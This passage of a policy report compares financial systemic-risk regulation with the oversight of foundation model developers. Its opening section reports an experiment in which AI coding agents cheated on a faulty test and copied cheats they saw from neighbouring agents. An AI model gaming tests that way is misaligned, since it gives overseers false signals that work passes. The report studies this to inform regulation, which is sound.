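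Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. In every round, agents could see the code that six neighbours had written in the round before. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent within three rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

The comparison between 44 and 2 percent does not by itself prove that neighbours caused the cheating. Vaid did not randomly choose which agents had a cheating neighbour, except for those next to the planted cheater, and some problems may lead to more cheating than others. But separate experiments, in which Vaid changed only what an agent could see, show that seeing a cheat can cause cheating. One accepted cheat in a team's shared record raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1, and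 from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Every agent in the large networks ran the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the experiment combines contagion with common exposure. A cheat could travel far because all the agents had the same weakness. A network of different models might slow the spread, but Vaid did not test one.

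Testing a single agent would have missed most of this cheating, because GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in only 7 percent of cases when it worked alone. Catching cheats was not enough to stop further cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better and held the cheating rate in the networks to 12 percent.

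These results are limited evidence about the wider economy. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and none of the agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. The agents also shared their work, whereas two clinics' chatbots normally never see each other's answers. This kind of contagion is therefore for now mainly a danger within a company's own team of agents. It could become a systemic risk in the financial sense if agents from different companies routinely work together.

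### Where the comparison with finance comes from

When the AI Now Institute suggested financial regulation as a parallel, it cited two earlier works. One was *Regulating AI and Machine Learning* (Black and Murray, 2019), which argued that governments were treating the risks of AI as risks to individuals, as they had mistakenly done with the internet in the 1990s. People can consent to a risk that falls on them alone, and a court can often compensate them for the harm. Consent does not work for a system on which everyone depends. A customer may accept the risk that one payment goes astray, but cannot accept the risk that all payments stop on behalf of everyone else. Black and Murray therefore wanted rules that apply before such products reach the market, as well as remedies afterwards.

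Their article only partly supports the institute's contrast between finance and the FDA. Where a harm is systemic and money cannot make up for it, they expect regulators to restrict development as well as use and to require extensive trials, as in aviation and nuclear power. They therefore treat systemic risk as a reason to require approval before use, rather than a reason to choose an alternative. They also use "systemic" more loosely than financial regulators do, applying it to the difficulty of explaining an algorithm's decisions. Their most useful lesson from finance is that regulators have to understand the system. They attribute the 2008 financial crisis largely to a failure to understand how financial markets worked.

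Jung and Srinivasa Desikan, writing for the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, came closer to the idea from financial regulation. They worried, among other things, that an AI system might fail after many organisations had built it into their operations. They proposed a category of "systemically important AI infrastructure" with five criteria: the model's size, its capabilities, whether it helps make significant decisions, its number of users and the sensitivity of its training data. Supervisors could search developers' usage data directly, much as bank supervisors can examine detailed data on mortgages.

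The criteria leave out how many other systems depend on a model and how quickly they could replace it. A very large new model could meet the criteria with hardly any customers, even though its withdrawal would disrupt little. The number of users is an imperfect substitute for these measures, because a chatbot with 100 million casual users may be easier to replace than a model whose only customer runs a country's ambulance service.

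### Where the comparison fails

A bank's supervisor can use its balance sheet to find out what it owes to other banks and estimate what they would lose if it failed. The accounts of the company that makes the symptom-checking chatbot do not show which foundation model it uses or how long it would take to switch to another. A law could require companies to report this, and regulators could then map which companies depend on which models. The map would still not show how much damage a fault in a model could do, because that depends on what the fault is.

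Losses in finance also have a common unit, so a supervisor can add up the losses of ten banks in dollars and compare the total with the capital the banks hold. One fault in a foundation model might cause a chatbot to miss heart attacks, hiring software to reject good applicants and an AI legal assistant to leak confidential files. Putting a price on each harm would help an insurer, but the total would depend heavily on the dollar value assigned to a missed heart attack. Regulators could instead use narrower measures, such as the number of patients who cannot get urgent advice for more than an hour, but these would not add up to a single figure for the whole economy.

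Misuse fits the comparison worst, and Jung and Srinivasa Desikan sensibly put it in a separate category from accidents. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, no application has failed and no fault has spread. Measures against shared failure, such as encouraging a variety of models, can make misuse easier. Suppose ten developers offer equally capable models, and each model has an independent 10 percent chance of having safeguards the criminal can get around. The variety protects a hospital that needs at least one working model, but the criminal also needs only one model with weak safeguards. The probability that at least one of the ten has weak safeguards is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single model.

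## Financial tools applied to foundation model developers

Financial regulators have many more tools than the scenario planning that the AI Now Institute described. Since 2008 they have ranked banks by how much damage their failure would do, made the most important ones hold extra capital, and required plans for their collapse. Examiners work inside the largest American banks all year. Most of these tools depend on knowing what a bank owns and owes, so they need substantial changes to suit a company that sells access to a model. Rules for the technology companies that banks depend on need much less change, and European officials already expect those rules to cover AI developers.

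### Scoring a developer's importance

International regulators score the world's largest banks every year and put those above a cutoff on a public list. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Global systemically important banks* sets out the method, which uses five categories. For each category, regulators calculate the bank's share of the total for all the banks in the sample and multiply it by 10,000. The bank's score is the simple average of the five results.

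A bank with 3 percent of the total in every category would score 300, and the cutoff is 130. The score is designed to measure how much harm a bank's failure would do, not how likely the failure is.

The November 2026 list of global systemically important banks has 29 banks. Those in its three lowest groups must hold extra capital worth 1, 1.5 or 2 percent of their risk-weighted assets (凤凰网, *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布*, 2026). Banks on the list also face closer supervision and stricter rules on how authorities could wind them up (ABA Banking Journal, 2024).

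An imaginary developer of foundation models might score as follows:

| Category | Examples of what regulators count for a bank | Possible counterpart for a developer | Developer's share (invented) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Loans and other exposures | Text that its models process | 12% | 1,200 |
| Interconnectedness | Money owed to and by other financial firms | Products that other companies build on its models | 20% | 2,000 |
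| Substitutability | Payments it handles, assets it looks after | Essential services with no tested replacement for its models | 5% | 500 |
| Complexity | Derivatives and assets that are hard to value | Modified versions, and agents that can act without supervision | 15% | 1,500 |
| Cross-border activity | Foreign assets and debts | Use outside its home country | 10% | 1,000 |

The overall score is 6,200 / 5, or 1,240, nearly ten times the cutoff of 130 for banks. Few companies supply foundation models, so each has a large share of every total. A regulator that kept the same cutoff would put almost every sizable developer on the list.

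The bank score's cap on substitutability would do real damage if applied to AI developers. The Basel Committee capped that category at 500 in 2013, after finding that it affected some banks' scores more than intended. A small developer might have 0.2 percent of the total for size, interconnectedness and complexity, and no foreign customers, but a model that runs 40 percent of the essential services that have no replacement. Without the cap, it would score (20 + 20 + 4,000 + 20 + 0) / 5, or 812. With the cap, it would score 112 and stay off the list. Supervisors can add a bank that falls below the cutoff, but only in exceptional cases. An AI regulator should leave out the cap, because a service that nobody can replace is the main thing it needs to find.

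The more serious problem is missing data. Banks with exposures above €200 billion must publish all 13 indicators behind the score. For AI, the best available figures come from surveys. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76 percent of the financial firms it surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57 percent used Google's, 35 percent Anthropic's and 15 percent DeepSeek's. The shares overlap because many firms use several suppliers. They don't measure how much a firm relies on a model, so a bank that uses one to summarise emails counts the same as a bank whose fraud checks would stop without it.

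Developers could report how much text their models process and where their customers are, but the figures on essential services would have to come from the customers.

Extra capital requirements give banks a reason to become less systemically important. A developer on a similar list could lower its score by helping customers keep a tested alternative. Scores based on shares of an industry's total also stay meaningful as the industry grows, unlike a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. American bank regulators use a second scoring method with fixed coefficients, and in March 2026 they proposed adjusting it every year for growth and inflation, according to the notice on govinfo.

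In the United States, a high score might not be enough to defend a designation in court. In 2016, a federal judge overturned the designation of the insurer MetLife, partly because regulators had not assessed how likely the company was to get into financial trouble or considered what designation would cost it.

### From a scenario to a requirement

A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would lose in a severe recession, so that the bank can hold that much beforehand. The American version works roughly like this:

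1. The Federal Reserve writes a scenario, such as one in which unemployment reaches 10 percent and house prices fall by 30 percent.
2. Statistical models based on decades of loan records estimate how many borrowers would default and what the bank would lose.
3. The Federal Reserve finds the lowest point that the bank's capital would reach, as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets.
4. The fall to that point, plus a year of planned dividends, becomes a buffer that the bank must hold on top of the legal minimum. The buffer is always at least 2.5 percent.

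Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of $500 billion and capital of $60 billion, or 12 percent. In the scenario it loses $20 billion, reducing its capital to 8 percent. That 4-point fall plus 0.5 points for planned dividends gives a buffer of 4.5 percent. Adding the legal minimum of 4.5 percent and the 1.5 percent required because the bank is on the list of important banks brings the total to 10.5 percent, or $52.5 billion. If its capital fell below that, the bank would have to limit dividends and bonuses.

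Regulators could treat the sudden loss of a foundation model in much the same way. In the earlier example of ten clinics that each advise 300 patients a day, an outage of their shared model leaves 2,400 patients without advice, even with the nurse line at full capacity. A regulator willing to let 300 patients go without advice could require backup for the other 2,100, for example by making seven clinics keep a second chatbot that runs on a different model.

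Stress-testing for wrong answers is much harder. Bank regulators can estimate the losses from a fall in house prices because they have records of what borrowers did in earlier recessions. Nobody has comparable records of how faults in a model lead to missed heart attacks. Regulators could instead run drills in which they plant a fault in a test copy of the chatbot, give its answers to the clinic's staff, and measure how long the staff take to notice. These drills would not show how many patients a real fault would harm.

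Firms can also prepare too narrowly for a scenario they know. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing more about the models and scenarios it uses in bank stress tests. This would make errors in the tests easier to challenge, but a bank could respond by choosing assets that happen to do well in them. An AI developer could similarly train its model on a published scenario.

### Insurance, reserves and spare capacity

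Capital, the amount by which a bank's assets exceed its debts, protects the bank against losses from any cause. The nearest equivalents for a model developer are insurance, money set aside for legal claims, and spare computing capacity.

Insurance works best when claims are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies that build products on foundation models, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer should expect about ten a year, and $20 million would cover them in roughly 998 years out of 1,000. If every claim comes from one fault in a shared model, the average cost is the same, but about once a century the insurer owes $1 billion. It would have to hold fifty times as much money or refuse to cover shared faults.

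A compulsory reserve would make a developer set aside its own money, which would help with developers that have too little money to be deterred by lawsuits. American law on nuclear power combines insurance with something like a reserve. Operators buy $500 million of private insurance for each site, and if the damage from an accident exceeds that amount, every operator contributes more than $150 million per reactor. With over 90 reactors, the pool comes to about $16 billion. A pool of four or five AI developers would need far larger contributions to reach that figure, but it would give each developer a financial interest in the others' safety.

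If a bank loses money and has enough capital, its depositors lose nothing. Neither arrangement protects people in this way, because paying the family of someone who died of a heart attack does not prevent the death, and no developer could set aside enough to pay for an epidemic.

Spare capacity is more useful when a model goes offline, because it replaces the service itself. Suppose developer A handles 50 percent of all demand, B handles 30 percent and C handles 20 percent, and that B and C could each take on a quarter more work than usual. If A shuts down, B and C could take on another 12.5 percent of all demand, which is a quarter of A's work. To replace A completely, they would have to keep as much capacity idle as they normally use, which would be very expensive.

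But much of A's work can wait. If a quarter of it is for hospitals, banks and other essential services, the spare capacity is just enough to cover that quarter, provided that someone has decided beforehand which customers go first. A regulator could therefore ask for a modest reserve and an agreed order of priority. This would work only for customers whose products can already run on B or C.

### Moving off a model that disappears

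Large banks must write resolution plans, often called living wills, which explain how authorities could close or sell the bank without stopping essential services. A plan identifies those services, the contracts and staff they need, and who would take over. Important banks must also issue debt that authorities can cancel or turn into shares, so investors pay for the rescue.

Authorities do not always follow such plans in a crisis. When Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan but instead arranged a takeover by UBS, with state support. Listing essential services in advance is useful even if authorities choose another course.

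The US export order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to cut off its Claude Fable 5 customers, shows how little warning a model's users may get. A hospital that relies on a symptom-checking chatbot could plan for that as follows:

| When | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| Beforehand | Lists every product that depends on the model, tests a second chatbot on another developer's model, and arranges extra nurses |
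| First hour | Takes the chatbot offline and sends urgent messages to nurses |
| First day | Switches to the second chatbot, with a nurse checking its advice |
| Following weeks | Compares the second chatbot's advice with patients' diagnoses before reducing the checks |

A bank that uses a model to screen payments for fraud could go back to older software and have staff check the largest payments, though it would block more honest customers for a while. It could shut down its customer service chatbot, since most questions about a lost card can go to a telephone line. The bank should devote most of its planning to fraud screening.

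The developer also needs a plan, which depends on why the model disappears. If the developer goes bankrupt, an administrator could use money set aside in advance to keep the servers running for, say, 90 days. A copy of the weights held by a third party would help only if somebody also had the computers and staff to run it. If the government withdraws a model because it is dangerous, continuing the service for everyone would defeat the purpose of the withdrawal.

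Banking is a less useful guide here, because authorities can usually transfer a failed bank's payments business without transferring what made the bank fail. In AI, the same model may provide the essential service and pose the danger. Two weeks after the June order, the government let trusted organisations on a list use Claude Mythos 5 again. A regulator could draw up such a list before an emergency and monitor the organisations on it more strictly, so that hospitals would not have to wait two weeks.

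### Supervisors inside the company

Teams of federal examiners work with the largest American banks all year. They read internal reports, question managers and follow up on earlier problems. A supervisor who visits every day can notice a risk as it grows, whereas a product reviewer gets a finished application for approval from the company.

Amodei's plan to put outside evaluators inside AI companies resembles bank supervision. Evaluators with roughly an employee's access could examine models that never go on sale and check whether test networks are cut off from the internet. The plan suits AI developers better than most tools from financial regulation, because what a developer does between releases matters at least as much as a bank's day-to-day behaviour.

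Giving evaluators access to an AI company does not ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in 2023, and supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. When evaluators find a serious weakness in an AI company, a regulator needs the power to set a deadline for fixing it and to suspend the model if the company misses that deadline.

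Political support for examiners can also weaken. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Examiners who spend years in one company may grow too sympathetic to it, so banking regulators rotate them. AI evaluators would be harder to rotate, because few people have the skills and many of them have worked for a developer.

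In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent body to vet AI models with help from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The body would be based on FINRA, a private organisation that American stockbrokers pay for and have to join. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can expel them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, the industry and the administration might soon agree on such a body, and its effectiveness would depend on how they designed it.

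FINRA can pay well enough to hire specialists, which would help in AI. But it has thousands of members, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a public agency, oversees it and approves its rules. A similar body for AI with half a dozen members would depend heavily on each one's money and cooperation. Without a public agency above it, the companies could easily end up supervising themselves.

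### Rules for critical technology suppliers

Financial regulators already supervise some companies that are not financial firms. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and the UK's critical third parties regime both cover technology suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. They are the closest thing to systemic risk regulation that could apply to foundation model developers without a new law.

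| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2025 | January 2025 |
| Who designates suppliers | Three European financial authorities | The Treasury |
| Suppliers designated by early December 2026 | 19 | 9 |
| Examples | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft | The same three cloud companies, Oracle, Bloomberg, BlackRock |
| Specialist model developers | None | None |
| Main powers | Demand information, inspect, make recommendations | Gather information, assess resilience, make and enforce rules |

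To decide which technology suppliers are critical, the European authorities start from registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes the four criteria they then apply, which are in essence how much disruption the supplier's failure would cause, how important its customers are, whether they rely on it for essential functions, and how hard it would be to replace. These criteria are much closer to what a regulator needs to know about a foundation model than the amount of computation used in training.

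Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 thought specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the scheme, but there was no timetable. The companies may hope that supervision will reassure banks that are nervous about buying from them.

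In January 2026, a committee of British MPs recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Four cloud companies came under the regime in July. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added five more suppliers in November, none of them a specialist model developer. The government expects the number of designated companies to stay small.

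The British regime was slow to make its first designations. According to HM Treasury (2024), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had monitored dependence on a few suppliers since 2017 and concluded in 2021 that it could threaten financial stability. Parliament passed the law in 2023, and the first designations took effect in 2026. In that time, developers released and replaced several generations of foundation models. Regulators could move faster with AI developers now that the law exists.

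The risk from outside suppliers is well documented. They caused a third of technology failures, according to the first annual report under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). That figure covers all kinds of technology, so it does not show how often AI models fail.

Designating the cloud companies may already give regulators partial oversight of some models, because a bank can use Claude through Amazon's cloud or an OpenAI model through Microsoft's. Regulators can examine whether the cloud service stays available, but the designation doesn't cover the company that trains the model and decides when to retire it. The bank may also buy software from another company without knowing which model it uses. According to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*, British financial firms will have to report more about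 their suppliers from 2027. This could make some of these supply chains easier to trace.

European overseers have fairly limited power over a supplier. If it refuses to provide information or accept an inspection, they can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for at most six months. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, that is about €1.1 million a day, or €200 million in total. They cannot order the supplier to follow a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can make banks stop using the supplier, but this threat becomes less believable the more the banks depend on that supplier. Many suppliers are American, and Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control European regulators will have over them.

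Both regimes protect only the financial sector. In the UK, oversight covers only the important services that a supplier provides to financial firms, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. If a model supports both a bank's payments and a hospital's appointments, financial regulators can examine its use in the payments but have no mandate to protect the appointments. Governments could extend the registers to hospitals and power companies fairly cheaply. They would then know which developers matter most before deciding how strictly to supervise them.

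The rules also focus on keeping a service running. A model that stays available but starts giving worse advice may not cause an operational incident. Finding that problem is largely up to each bank.

### How banks check models they did not build

Banks have used statistical models for lending and trading for decades, and regulators expect them to check those models. In 2011, American regulators issued guidance saying that banks should keep an inventory of their models, have independent staff test each one, and monitor its results in use. They used the term "effective challenge" for criticism by people who understand the model and have enough authority to get it changed.

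The guidance also applied to models that banks bought from outside suppliers. A bank was supposed to ask the supplier for evidence of how it had built and tested the model, and to learn the model's limits. If the supplier kept details secret, the bank had to rely more on its own tests, such as changing the inputs and comparing the outputs with another model's. The bank also needed a plan in case it lost access to the model.

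British principles from 2023 expect a bank to make sure that a supplier has validated its model to the bank's own standard. The principles do not single out any technology, but regulators deliberately included factors that matter for AI, according to Financial Institutions News. They treat the bank as responsible for the product, as the FDA does with device makers.

A bank can apply these tools to a credit model with 30 inputs. It can change an applicant's income, keep everything else the same, and see whether the result makes sense. A language model that reads a customer's letters has no short list of inputs to vary, and the supplier may replace the model before the bank has finished testing it. The bank can still use its own past cases to test how often the system makes the right decision.

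In practice, few banks seem to know their suppliers' AI well. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, third parties supplied 53 percent of the AI systems that financial firms considered most important. Only 24 percent of firms said they understood these systems deeply, and 81 percent relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). The figures are approximate because they come from about 100 firms reporting on themselves, and firms have a reason to overstate their understanding to a regulator.

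If large banks with specialist staff and years of practice have to take suppliers at their word, a small health company will do no better. Banks could at least share the work. Fifty of them could pay for one thorough examination of a model's training and known faults, and each would then test only its own use of the model. A supervisor of critical suppliers could require the developer to cooperate, which no bank can do by itself.

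American regulators have moved in the other direction with the newest systems. Federal banking agencies excluded AI agents from their guidance in 2026, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). A group of state attorneys general wants Congress to do the opposite. There are reasons not to apply rules for credit models to agents that can send emails and move money, but banks still need to know what regulators expect.

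### Does finance avoid the need to list harms?

The AI Now Institute turned to finance because nobody can list all of a foundation model's possible harms in advance. But somebody still has to imagine the scenario for a stress test. The best-known failure of a stress test involves Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies behind much of the American mortgage market. Their regulator used the test to decide how much capital they needed. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) found that the fall in house prices in its scenario was far too mild, and that the regulator left its statistical model unchanged for as long as the stress-test rule was in force, even as the mortgage market changed. The government had to take over both companies in September 2008.

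Financial regulators can miss dangers, as AI testers can, and their tests can also become outdated. The best defence of the financial approach is that buffers and resolution plans limit damage whatever its cause. The 2020 pandemic partly supports this. American unemployment rose above 14 percent that April, well past the 10 percent peak in the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for the year. The large banks stayed solvent, although they had not built up their capital with a pandemic in mind. But governments and central banks also spent enormous sums supporting borrowers and markets, so the buffers only partly explain why the banks stayed solvent.

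Regulators still need imagination to decide how big a buffer should be, but that is easier than working out what might go wrong. A hospital can plan for a month without its model even if it doesn't know whether a bankruptcy, a court order or a cyberattack would cause the loss. Financial tools therefore largely remove the need for a complete list of causes when the risk is losing a service.

The reply is much weaker for other harms. If a model gives bad advice for a year before anyone notices, a backup doesn't help until then. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, neither the developer's money nor a second model will contain the damage. For hazards like that, the case for approval before release still stands.

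### Approval for financial products

Financial regulation and FDA-style approval overlap more than the AI Now Institute's contrast suggests. After the 2008 crisis, several legal scholars wanted regulators to approve complex financial products before anyone could sell them. In *An FDA for Financial Innovation*, Posner and Weyl (2013) proposed an agency that would approve a new product only if people were more likely to use it for insurance than for gambling. The agency would probably approve a contract that pays a farmer when wheat prices fall, but it might reject one that mostly lets outsiders bet on other people's mortgages.

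In *License to Deal*, Omarova (2012) proposed a broader review. A firm would have to show that its product had a useful economic purpose, that the firm could manage the risks, and that the product would not endanger the financial system. The first requirement had an American precedent. Until 2000, exchanges had to convince a regulator that a new futures contract served an economic purpose. Congress then let them certify new contracts themselves.

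Approval of financial products has some of the same weaknesses as approval of AI. A bank can change a contract slightly and call it new, and buyers may use a product meant for insurance to gamble. But Omarova's review would cover what happens when many firms use the same product, which the FDA's does not. An AI regulator could likewise approve a symptom-checking chatbot for ten clinics after a good trial, but require a tested backup on another developer's model before the maker could sell it to a thousand.
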